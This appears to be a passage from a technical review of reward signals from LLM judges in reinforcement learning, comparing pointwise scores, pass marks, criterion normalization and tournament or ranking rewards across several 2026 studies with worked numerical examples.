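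| Dr. GRPO | Cancels | Shrinks the advantages | Compression that differs between tasks |
| Learned baseline | Cancels once the baseline adapts | Shrinks the advantages | A shift that changes during training |
| Pass mark | Changes who passes | Changes who passes | A shift |
| Sum of criteria, then GRPO | Cancels | Cancels without noise | Compression that differs between criteria |
| Preference pairs | Cancels | Removes pairs | Compression |

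**Learned baselines.** PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to predict the reward from the text so far. If the only reward comes at the end and the algorithm doesn't discount it, the advantage at token $t$ is

$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $V(s_t)$ is the prediction. A constant shift cancels once the second model has learned to expect it. But suppose the judge's provider updates the judge midway through a run, and its scores drop by 10 points out of 100. Until the predictions catch up, every rollout looks 10 points worse than expected. In the group of eight summaries above, that is 2.7 times the standard deviation of quality. The error has no direction on average, by the same argument as for the bonus $B$, but it swamps the real differences in any one batch. GRPO avoids the problem because its mean comes from the same judge at the same moment.

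PPO compares a rollout's reward with a second model's prediction, not with the rewards of its group, so the judge must also be consistent between tasks in a way that the second model can predict. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that developers usually normalize the resulting advantages over the whole batch. This removes score compression that all tasks share, but not differences in compression between tasks.

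A developer can turn the score into a reward of 1 if it reaches a pass mark and 0 otherwise. Because the pass mark stays fixed, a shift in all the judge's scores can change which responses pass. With exact scores and a pass mark of 85, five of the eight summaries pass. Only two pass if the judge is 4 points harsher. All eight pass if it is 5 points more lenient, so their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them.

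By Bay and Yearick's formula, if scores follow a normal distribution and half of them pass, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are uniform, meaning that all eight pass or all eight fail. Shifting the scores by one standard deviation raises that share to 25%, and shifting them by two raises it to 83%. When a judge favours certain values, a small change in the pass mark can also have a large effect. If the judge rounds to tens, for example, raising the pass mark from 80 to 81 cuts the number of summaries that pass from eight to five.

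*DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with a method that reinforces every correct answer equally and ignores the wrong ones. GRPO did better on two maths benchmarks. This suggests that graded rewards help, but GRPO also penalized poor answers, which may explain some of the difference.

Pass marks can also be part of a larger reward. Yu and colleagues set a response's whole reward to zero if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or at least 0.5 but below 1 on two of them. Some of these scores come from a judge that can give only 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge that is one step too harsh on two essential criteria could therefore reduce the reward for an otherwise perfect response to zero.

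**Sums of criterion scores.** When the code adds up several scores before calculating advantages, each score's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that high-variance components can therefore dominate even when the developer meant the others to count. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1, but the judge's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and its style scores one of 3. Multiplying weight by spread gives 1.5 for accuracy and 3 for style, so style has twice the influence. A summary that scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for style totals 28, while one that scores 7 and 9 totals 30.

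When a judge happens to use more of the scale for style than for other qualities, the policy learns to write stylishly. This is a more serious fault than ordinary compression because more data won't correct it.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalizing each criterion within the group before adding them, then rescaling the total over the whole batch. Its main argument is that GRPO loses information. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no criteria, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better rollout meets one more criterion than the other or two more. GDPO can make the advantage gap twice as large in the second case as in the first. But ignoring the size of the score gap is also how GRPO cancels compression. Developers should want to keep the gaps if they trust them, but may not if they suspect that the judge compresses them on some tasks.

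In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, separate normalization led to higher rewards on both. Ordinary GRPO without the division matched separate normalization on correctness but failed to converge on format, which is consistent with the correctness reward dominating because of its wider range. Both rewards came from fixed rules, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with a noisy judge.

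Noise could be a real problem when each criterion is normalized separately. If eight summaries are equally concise but the judge gives one a 7 and the rest an 8, that summary's normalized conciseness score is −2.65, as extreme as if it had been far too long. In a plain sum, the stray point would matter little next to large differences on other criteria. But noise can also dominate a plain sum when summaries that score higher on one criterion score lower on another. If three summaries score 8, 7 and 6 for coverage and 4, 5 and 6 for brevity, every total is 12, and a single stray point then decides the whole group's advantages. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this shrinking standard deviation of the totals, the denominator in normalization, as a reason to normalize separately.

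Researchers also disagree about what the weights should mean. *BalCapRL* (2026) objects that GRPO treats any two responses with the same total alike, even if their strengths differ. But if the weights express the trade-off the developer wants, equal totals should earn equal rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the related objection that separate normalization still weights the criteria implicitly, in a way the developer doesn't choose.

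Yu and colleagues stretch the scores for each criterion instead. They noticed that a text with one mistake and a text with ten could both score above 0.9 on a similarity measure. If every response in the group scores above the threshold for failure, their code moves the lowest score to 0.5 and the highest to 1, so a range from 0.90 to 0.98 becomes one from 0.5 to 1. The threshold keeps the code from giving full credit to the best response in a group where all of them failed. Stretching makes the spread of scores more equal across criteria, but it enlarges differences caused by noise by the same factor as differences in quality.

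Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from pairs in which one output is marked as better. A developer can build these pairs from pointwise scores by taking the higher-scored output as the winner, as Fu and colleagues do when they test their judge against known preferences. A shift that affects both scores equally doesn't change the winner. Compression without noise or rounding wouldn't affect training either, because it preserves the order of the scores and standard DPO ignores the gap between them.

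Many developers would also want a minimum gap, to avoid training on pairs that differ only by noise. With a minimum of 5 points, the exact scores of the eight summaries produce 14 pairs. After compression to a slope of 0.3, the largest gap is 3.6 points, so no pairs remain. Rounding to tens without compression produces 15 pairs, but five of them have a true gap below 5 points, including the pair of 84 and 86. Four pairs that should qualify are missing because both summaries received a 90. DPO gives the pair of 84 and 86 the same label as the pair of 81 and 93, so the label doesn't show that the first preference is much weaker.

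## Training runs with coarse and fine judge scores

In theory, a policy should learn more from a judge that gives different scores to more of its rollouts. Several groups trained policies under different scoring schemes in 2026, and their results support this for a capable judge but not for a weak one. The results also show that a low tie rate is a poor guide to reward quality.

### Ratings against true-or-false verdicts

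*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, by Zhang and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison. They used GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on the medical and scientific questions that Gunjal and colleagues had compiled. Each policy wrote eight responses to each question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, and it assessed each rubric criterion in a separate call. In some runs it answered true or false, and in others it gave a whole number from 0 to 10.

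A rating counts as partial credit, so a 6 on a criterion with weight 5 contributes 3 points. With criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, true-or-false verdicts can produce only seven different rewards, while ratings can produce 99.

Zhang and colleagues used two measures of how well each format separated the responses. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over all groups. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward. In their example, eight responses receive rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The six equal rewards form 15 of the group's 28 pairs, so the tie rate is 53.6%, but the group is not uniform. GRPO would give each of the six tied responses an advantage of 0.47, the seventh −0.28 and the eighth −2.56. The policy still learns to avoid the worst response, but it learns nothing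 about the differences among the best six.

With true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs tied during the first 80 training steps, and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and lowered the uniform-group rate in seven.

A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject. The table shows how many points higher or lower, out of 100, a policy scored when its training judge gave ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts.

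| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.1 | −1.1 | +2.9 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | +0.8 | +0.5 | +3.2 | −0.2 |

Ratings did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, since 16 coin tosses produce at least 10 heads 23% of the time. The seven wins out of eight with GPT-OSS-20B are more persuasive, but the average gain was only 1.1 points, and each trained policy contributes two of the eight results. Some of the larger differences are also uncertain. In the comparison with the 2.9-point gain, scores from repeated runs with ratings had a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

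A repeat of the comparison used Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. Training with ratings gave scores 0.4 to 2.4 points higher on three of the four test sets and 1.0 point lower on the fourth. These figures use the best score from any checkpoint and include no measure of variation between runs.

### Were the ratings more accurate?

Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with those of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, even though its ratings usually trained better policies. Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate with ratings in three of four settings, but they seldom improved the policy. The researchers conclude that a judge's better verdicts are not always more useful for training.

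However, their accuracy figures for the two formats are hard to compare, because a rating one point from the reference counts as 90% correct, while a true-or-false verdict gets no partial credit. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests on synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time for the one yes-or-no criterion, but only 38% to 58% of the time for four criteria with ordered levels. Counting ratings within one level of the reference as correct raised the range for those four criteria to 85% to 93%.

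The same problem affects the finding that ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings. A judge that switches at random between "true" and "false" agrees with itself half the time. A judge that switches at random between 5 and 6 gets 95% agreement under the paper's formula, which counts a one-point change as only 10% disagreement.

Accuracy over all criteria also isn't what GRPO needs, because it only compares responses to the same question.

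### More ties, better policies

Zhang and colleagues also tested variations on their standard prompt for true-or-false verdicts, in which the judge writes a critique and then gives its verdict. In the variations, the judge gave the verdict first, wrote no critique, or judged all the criteria in one call. The table averages each judge's results over four training settings for the first two measures and eight test results for the last.

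| Judge | Output | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Critique, then verdict | 33% | 6% | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Verdict, then critique | 39% | 10% | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Verdict only | 40% | 10% | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All criteria in one call | 50% | 19% | 32.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Critique, then verdict | 32% | 5% | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Verdict, then critique | 31% | 5% | 35.3 |
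| GPT-OSS-20B | Verdict only | 41% | 15% | 35.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | All criteria in one call | 34% | 7% | 34.8 |

With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, putting the verdict first produced more ties in all four training settings but raised all eight test scores, so a low tie rate can't fully explain a better policy. Noise also breaks ties, and a judge that chose rewards at random from a fine scale would almost never produce a tie. Two equally good responses may get different verdicts because their critiques differ, which lowers the tie rate without adding information about quality.

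In one extreme case, Qwen3-1.7B trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-20B as a judge that gave only verdicts. The tie rate was 69%, compared with 35% for the standard prompt, and 39% of groups were uniform, compared with 6%. The trained policies still scored almost the same, 26.2 against 26.1 on HealthBench and 32.3 against 32.1 on the other medical test. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run, so the gap between them may have narrowed later.

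Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weak judge's verdict, which would explain why the verdict should come first. They did not test this, and their results count against it as a full explanation. A judge that gives only a verdict also has no critique to anchor it, but with Qwen2.5-3B the verdict-only prompt beat the standard one in only four of eight tests and never beat the prompt that asked for a verdict and then a critique. A critique can't influence a verdict the judge has already given, so the gap between those last two prompts must come from their wording or from chance. Researchers could test anchoring directly by giving the judge deliberately wrong critiques and measuring how far its verdicts moved.

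The order of the verdict and explanation also complicates the earlier comparison. The printed rating prompt puts the score before the explanation, while the standard true-or-false prompt puts the explanation first. If the judges followed these instructions, switching to ratings changed both the order and the fineness of the scale.

A fairer comparison is between ratings and the true-or-false prompt that puts the verdict first. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings still do better on seven of eight tests, by 1.1 points on average. With Qwen2.5-3B, they do worse on all eight, by 1.5 points on average. A finer scale therefore seems to help only if the judge can use the extra values reliably. But the two judges differ in many other ways, so confirming this would require comparing more judges.

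### All the criteria in one call

Judging all the criteria in one call takes fewer calls, but policies trained this way did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. The tie rate rose most when Qwen2.5-3B judged scientific answers, from 33% to 57% for one policy and from 26% to 64% for the other. The uniform-group rate rose from 5% to 25% and from 3% to 34%, respectively. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, no tie rate rose by more than 7 percentage points.

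The weaker judge returned "true" more often at every position in the list, especially early and in the middle. This probably explains many of the ties, since responses judged to meet every criterion all receive the maximum reward. This ceiling effect comes from the prompt's layout, even though each verdict is binary.

Zhang and colleagues also tested fine scores without training. Two judges rated each response as a whole from 0 to 100, using a prompt that described six points on the scale. Choosing the highest-rated of 4 responses improved the average grade by 7.8 points over a single response, and choosing from 40 improved it by 17.2. The judges could therefore find better responses to the same question, although they could see the final grader's rubric.

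### Changing only the judge

The choice of judge can matter more than the format of its scores. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges and the same rubrics. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave each response a single rating. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 25.7, and the trained policies scored from 29.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 33.9 with GPT-4o-mini.

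A more expensive judge was not necessarily better. The policy trained with GPT-4o scored 33.5, slightly below the one trained with GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which may have favoured the policy it had trained. When the researchers regraded the same responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, that policy's score fell from 33.9 to 30.8, while the score of the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 fell only from 33.8 to 33.2. Policies trained with different judges still differed in quality, but their ranking changed slightly.

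The evidence from science questions is weaker. On half of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge. When the researchers tested one policy per judge on all the questions, with the answer choices in ten different orders, the range shrank to 36.1–38.4%.

These runs do not show which property of a judge matters, because the judges may have differed in knowledge, strictness and use of the scale. Training with them also led to responses of different lengths. On a subset of 1,000 medical prompts, 97% of responses from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 16% for the policy trained with Gemini.

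### Averaging two judges and filtering their disagreements

Liu and colleagues then trained a policy on a simple average of the ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek. It scored 30.7, between the policies trained with Gemini alone (29.6) and DeepSeek alone (33.8). Averaging can reduce random errors, but it gives the weaker judge half the influence, or more than half if its ratings are more spread out than the other judge's.

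Their proposed method changes the average in two ways. First, it replaces each printed rating with the expected score $E_j$ and gives more weight to judges whose probabilities are less spread out:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}_j} \qquad r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a score of 4 and another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first has a weight of 1. The second has an expected score of 3 and a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5. The weighted average is 3.67, and the reward is 0.73.

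This formula treats a narrow distribution as a sign of confidence. A judge that puts nearly all its probability on a favoured value also has a narrow distribution, so the formula could give extra weight to the judge with the stronger scale-use bias.

Second, the method removes rollouts on which the judges disagree by more than a set share of the scale, such as 30%, which is 1.2 levels on a scale from 1 to 5. The code replaces each such rollout's reward with the average of the remaining rewards in its group, so the rollout's advantage is zero.

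| Judges | Reward | Disagreements removed | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | No | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | Yes | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted expected scores | No | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted expected scores | Yes | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Printed ratings | Yes | 29.5 |

The full method scored 36.4, which is 2.5 points above the best single judge, and it also ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the responses. On GPQA Diamond it led by only 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant.

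The last two rows are a rare comparison of expected and printed scores as rewards, and the gap of 6.9 points is large. But the weighting also differs between the rows, and the scale may differ too, because the paper lists a scale of 1 to 5 for expected scores and either 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 for printed ones.

Another problem is that the confidence intervals for HealthBench reflect the choice of test prompts, not how much scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. In a test of several thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek, the score was 31.4 with no rollouts removed, 27.3 with 2% removed, 33.0 with 5% removed, and 30.1 with 9% removed. Much of this movement may be chance, since it is hard to see why removing 2% of rollouts would do serious harm while removing 5% would help.

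Weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely rating, instead of by $c_j$, lowered the score on the smaller test from 33.6 to 21.4, below the untrained model's score. The drop is surprising because the two formulas often give similar rewards. If one judge is certain of a 4 and the other gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the weighted average is 4.18 with $c_j$ and 4.15 with the other weights. The 12-point drop suggests that the training was unstable, that the weights had an effect the paper does not explain, or both.

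The filter may also remove useful rollouts. In four later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, it removed about 25% of rollouts, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those removed. Many of these disagreements could reflect a difference in strictness, which would cancel in GRPO if it were the same for every rollout. If one judge rated everything 1.3 levels higher than the other, the filter would flag every rollout, even if the judges ranked them identically. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing their ratings would avoid this, but the researchers did not test that change.

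### Stretching scores that are too close together

Another approach is to enlarge the differences between scores after the judge has given them. Yu and colleagues do this by stretching each criterion's scores within a group. Their code stretches the scores to the range 0.5 to 1 if they all pass, 0 to 0.5 if they all fail, and 0 to 1 if some pass and some fail.

Stretching enlarges noise too. If the scores in a group run from 0.90 to 0.92 only because of random error, stretching them to span 0.5 to 1 multiplies that error by 25.

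The problem gets worse because the stretched scores also determine whether a response loses its entire reward for only partly satisfying two essential criteria. If the best response scores 0.91 and another scores 0.90 on both criteria, stretching can turn these scores into 1 and 0.5. The first response then keeps its reward and the second gets nothing.

Yu and colleagues designed the method mainly for scores from fixed programs. If the threshold is 0.5, the formula leaves their language-model judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, so it would not spread them out.

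The training results do not show the effect of stretching alone. The full system improved the average over 15 visual benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training on checkable answers alone, but it also added rubrics, a specially trained judge and rules for essential criteria. The ablations, which remove or change one part at a time, test the judge rather than the stretching.

### Using the pattern of verdicts

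A developer can also break ties without asking the judge for a finer score. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a rubric like an exam, in which some questions are harder than others and some are better at separating strong students from weak ones. Their model gives a response of quality $z$ the following probability of meeting criterion $j$:

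$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

Here $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

Suppose three equally weighted criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and the other settings equal 1. One summary meets the two easier criteria, and another meets the two harder ones. Both meet two criteria, so ordinary points give them the same reward. The model estimates their qualities as 0.34 and 0.25, respectively. The second estimate is lower because failing the easiest criterion reduces it more than meeting the hardest one raises it.

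This reduced the number of tied pairs by between 2% and 58%, depending on the dataset and policy. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, responses met an average of 75.1% of criteria across four datasets, up from 73.4% with ordinary points. The average barely changed for two other policies, falling by 0.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B and rising by 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from one training run.

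The ablations suggest that breaking ties alone was not enough. Yazdani and colleagues tried the same type of reward with $a_j$ fixed at 1 and each criterion's difficulty based on how often responses had met it. This version can also separate responses that meet the same number of criteria, but it scored at most about 0.2 points higher than a reward based on ordinary points. The score rose by another 1.0 to 1.2 points when a network predicted $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the question and criterion, and by 0.5 more when the network kept learning during training.

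Noise affects this method too. In one test, the researchers changed some verdicts and checked how closely the resulting advantages matched those from the original verdicts. The item-response reward did better than a simple count of criteria when the errors affected only some criteria, but the count did better when errors were equally likely on every criterion or when the judge was more lenient toward certain response lengths.

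The model also assumes that all the criteria measure one shared kind of quality. This may be reasonable for a set of facts an answer should include, but less so for a rubric that rewards both coverage and brevity. The reward also ignores the points the developer assigned to each criterion, so an important criterion may have little influence if its verdict is only weakly related to the rest of the response.

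### Direct tests of a scale or an anchor

Liu and colleagues made one comparison in which only the judges' scale changed. They trained one policy with ratings from 1 to 5 and another with ratings from 1 to 7. Both runs used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, without removing disagreements. On 1,000 medical prompts, the policy trained with the 1-to-5 scale scored 26.3 and the other scored 25.4. This 0.9-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in similar results, which is about 2 points in either direction.

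This is weak evidence that the scale doesn't matter. The untrained model scored 26.6 on the same prompts, so neither policy had improved by this measure. Comparing two unsuccessful runs is unlikely to show which scale is better for learning. The judges' expected scores could also fall between whole numbers, so two extra levels would matter less than they would for printed ratings. The test changed both the range and the number of values, and it omitted the scales that caused the largest errors in judges, such as those with an awkward maximum.

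None of these four studies trained policies with and without an anchor in the judge's prompt while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether the shifts in judges' scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured would change what a policy learns. The closest experiment changed where the critique appeared in the judge's reply, but it didn't vary any number that could pull the score up or down.

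## What happens to the signal as the agent improves

A judge that separates good rollouts from bad ones early in training may struggle to do so later, because a better policy produces rollouts that are harder to tell apart. Several research groups have responded by replacing scores with rankings. Policies trained on rankings usually did better, but the pointwise scoring they were compared against was rarely as good as it could have been.

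### How the differences disappear

At the start of training, some research summaries cover the main studies and others miss them, so scores of 4, 6 and 8 reflect real differences. After enough training, nearly every summary covers the main studies, and the eight summaries in a group differ only in details. All of them deserve scores between 8 and 9, and a judge that favours whole numbers gives most of them an 8. The judge's noise hasn't shrunk, though, and GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

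As with compression, noise then makes up more of each update. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points out of 100, and the standard deviation of quality within a group falls from 10 points to 2, then quality accounts for 31% of the variance in scores, down from 92%.

A rollout that scores 9 when the other seven score 8 gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, whether it cited an important trial that the others missed or the judge gave it a 9 by chance. If all eight rollouts are equally good and the judge gives each of them a 9 one time in ten, about 57% of such groups will contain at least one 9 and produce a full-sized update by chance alone.

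### Rankings from a knockout tournament

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, call this loss of signal "discriminative collapse". They train agents to plan trips and write research reports, and describe groups of rollouts whose rewards all fall in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When they scored the same rollouts repeatedly for one query, the noise was about as large as the spread of scores within the group.

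The spread of scores within a group already includes the noise, so if the noise's standard deviation is 80% of the group's, quality accounts for only 36% of the variance. One query can't show how common this problem is, and the comparison doesn't show whether it grew during training.

ArenaRL turns comparisons into rewards in three steps:

1. The policy produces one rollout at temperature zero and samples the rest at random. The judge compares each sampled rollout with the temperature-zero one, which gives a rough initial order.
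2. The rollouts enter a knockout tournament. The initial order determines the pairings, so that the best rollouts are unlikely to eliminate each other early.
3. The code ranks the rollouts by how many rounds they survived, and breaks ties by their average marks in earlier matches.

With $N$ rollouts and ranks from 0 for the best to $N-1$ for the worst, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{N-1}$$

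For eight rollouts, GRPO turns these rewards into evenly spaced advantages from 1.53 to −1.53. A rollout that scores highest by chance therefore gets an advantage of 1.53, compared with 2.65 in the earlier example.

Each of the two stages takes $N-1$ matches, and the judge evaluates every match in both orders. Sixteen rollouts need 60 judge calls, compared with 16 for pointwise scores and 240 for comparing every pair in both orders.

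The table compares ArenaRL with GRPO using pointwise scores. Both started from the same version of Qwen3-8B, already trained on example rollouts. The win rates are against rollouts from strong commercial models.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports, win rate | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Research tasks with a valid answer | 32% | 17% | 99% |
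| Writing, average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

The gains are large, but the comparison changed more than the form of the reward. The pointwise judge read only the final answer, while the tournament judge also read the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which counted for 60% of its score on travel tasks and half on research tasks. The win rate for research reports also counts only valid answers, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on just 17 tasks.

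The tournament judge still rates both rollouts from 0 to 10 on several criteria, and the higher total wins. In a test with eight rollouts per group, Zhang and colleagues ranked the rollouts using only their marks from the comparison with the temperature-zero rollout. The travel win rate was 27.8%, compared with 32.5% for the full tournament and 32.9% for comparing every pair. About 70% of the tournament's gain over the starting model therefore did not require comparing the sampled rollouts with each other. Giving the judge a common reference, or letting it read the tool calls, may have mattered more than the knockout format.

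Qwen3-Max was the judge during training and also one of the two judges in the travel and research tests, and this overlap could favour ArenaRL. However, the test verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time, so the gains probably aren't just a fit to one model's preferences.

### Repeated tournaments without marks

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why scores might stop distinguishing between rollouts. A policy may quickly learn to satisfy the easiest criteria, such as those about style. Scores on these criteria then stop varying, while harder qualities such as use of evidence still need work.

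The judge picks winners instead of giving scores. The code shuffles eight rollouts into pairs, and the winner of each pair earns a point and advances. The champion gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four none. The code repeats the tournament with new pairings, adds up the points and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. In another version, the judge picks two winners from each set of four.

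The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write reports, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model scored 32.1. GDPO normalizes each criterion's scores separately. The tournament averages cover all ten designs, which differed in the number of repeats and the size of the comparisons.

| Reward | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
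| One overall score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| A score for each criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| A score for each criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Share of wins over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average design | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best design at that step | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The policy trained on one overall score lost everything it had gained by step 600. This could have happened because the judge could no longer tell the rollouts apart, but the paper doesn't report how the spread of scores changed. Pointwise scores don't always fail, since GDPO, which also uses them, caught up with the comparison of all pairs by step 1,100.

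The best of the ten tournament designs finished 4.4 points ahead of GDPO, but the average design was only 1.1 points ahead, and four did worse than GDPO. When the tournament used pairs, repeating it two, three and four times gave scores of 53.0, 47.8 and 55.0 at step 1,100. Each score comes from a single training run, and it is hard to see why three repeats should be worse than two or four, so chance may account for several points.

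Yang and colleagues also had a different judge, Qwen3-30B, regrade the policies from step 600. The four tournament policies scored 38.6 to 43.1, while the best pointwise policy scored 33.5, so the tournaments' lead didn't depend entirely on the original judge. The regrading didn't include step 1,100, where GDPO had caught up. On a set of health questions, the gap was much smaller. Tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5, and the best pointwise method scored 50.6.

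Three tournaments take 21 judge calls per group, compared with 28 for all pairs and 8 for one overall score per rollout. The number of calls understates how much time tournaments take. Training with even a single tournament, which needs only 7 calls, took 60 hours, while pointwise training took 11.5. The judge has to read two long reports for each comparison, and each round can't start until the previous one has finished.

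### Reusing earlier judgments

*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces this cost by keeping an ordered list of earlier responses to each task. The judge reads each new rollout alongside the list and places it in the order. If several rollouts get the same place, one more judge call ranks them, and the code converts the final order into evenly spaced rewards. A rollout that beats everything on the list can join it, so the scale extends upward as the policy improves. The lists started with four responses and averaged 7.5 after four passes through the training tasks.

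The paper also compares the methods more evenly. Each method trained Qwen3-8B with the same judge and eight rollouts per task. The scores are averages over four chat and writing benchmarks.

| Method | Average score | Judge calls | Tokens processed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score | 53.1 | 31,000 | 25 million |
| DAPO, one overall score | 53.4 | 31,000 | 24 million |
| GDPO, a score for each criterion | 48.6 | 144,000 | 87 million |
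| Tournament-GRPO | 56.8 | 84,000 | 157 million |
| ArenaRL | 57.5 | 101,000 | 155 million |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37,000 | 89 million |

Rankings still do better, but by only about 3 to 4 points. GDPO, the best pointwise method in Yang and colleagues' experiment, did worse than ordinary GRPO in this one, so neither is reliably the stronger baseline. The same model was the judge in both training and testing, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

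One experiment supports the idea that ties were the problem. When the researchers left out the extra call and gave rollouts in the same gap the same rank, the average fell from 57.3 to 54.3, only 0.9 points above DAPO. Most of RankBuffer's lead therefore depended on separating rollouts of similar quality. A plot from near the end of training also shows the advantages from pointwise scores bunched together, but it covers only one step, so it can't show a trend.

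A reward based on ranking can also reach the top of its scale as the agent improves. *RankBuffer* tested a version of the method in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which rewards each rollout for the number of fixed reference responses it beats. With seven references, the policy averaged 51.6, below ordinary GRPO. A likely reason is that a good policy beats all seven references most of the time, so many rollouts tie at the maximum reward.

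If so, extending the list during training should help, but the evidence is mixed. Freezing RankBuffer's list after the first pass lowered the average from 57.3 to 55.0 when the initial responses came from an existing dataset, but raised it from 55.3 to 56.5 when they came from the policy itself.

### The same problem in images

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already described the problem in image generation. The rewards came from models trained to score images, not from a prompted judge, and similar images received nearly equal scores. During training, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark images.

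The researchers attribute this deterioration to an "illusory advantage", in which dividing by a small standard deviation turns trivial gaps between rewards into large advantages. Their method compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's share of wins as its reward. They report less deterioration and a 5.84% improvement on their own benchmark.

The paper's explanation is incomplete. It shows that the update contains a factor of one over the standard deviation, but this factor multiplies score gaps that shrink at the same rate, so the advantages don't grow. The paper also counts the wider spread of win rates as a benefit, but its method divides the win rates by their standard deviation too, which removes that benefit.

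Once the real differences between images are small, even a slight but consistent preference for dark images can decide which one scores higher. Random noise alone wouldn't make every image darker. Pairwise comparison helps if the model making the comparisons doesn't share this preference, but a model that also favoured dark images would cause the same drift.

### The case for keeping scores

Pointwise scores are cheaper, and they can show that a whole group is poor. If eight summaries all get a 2, the developer can see that the task is too hard or that something has broken. A ranking gives the best of these summaries the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average either way, but the developer can still use the average pointwise score to decide whether to drop a task or stop a failing run.

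Rewarding the best of a poor group can still help an agent improve. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one kind of travel task without example rollouts. Its score rose from 0 to 71% by step 160, so the rankings must have reflected useful differences among poor attempts.

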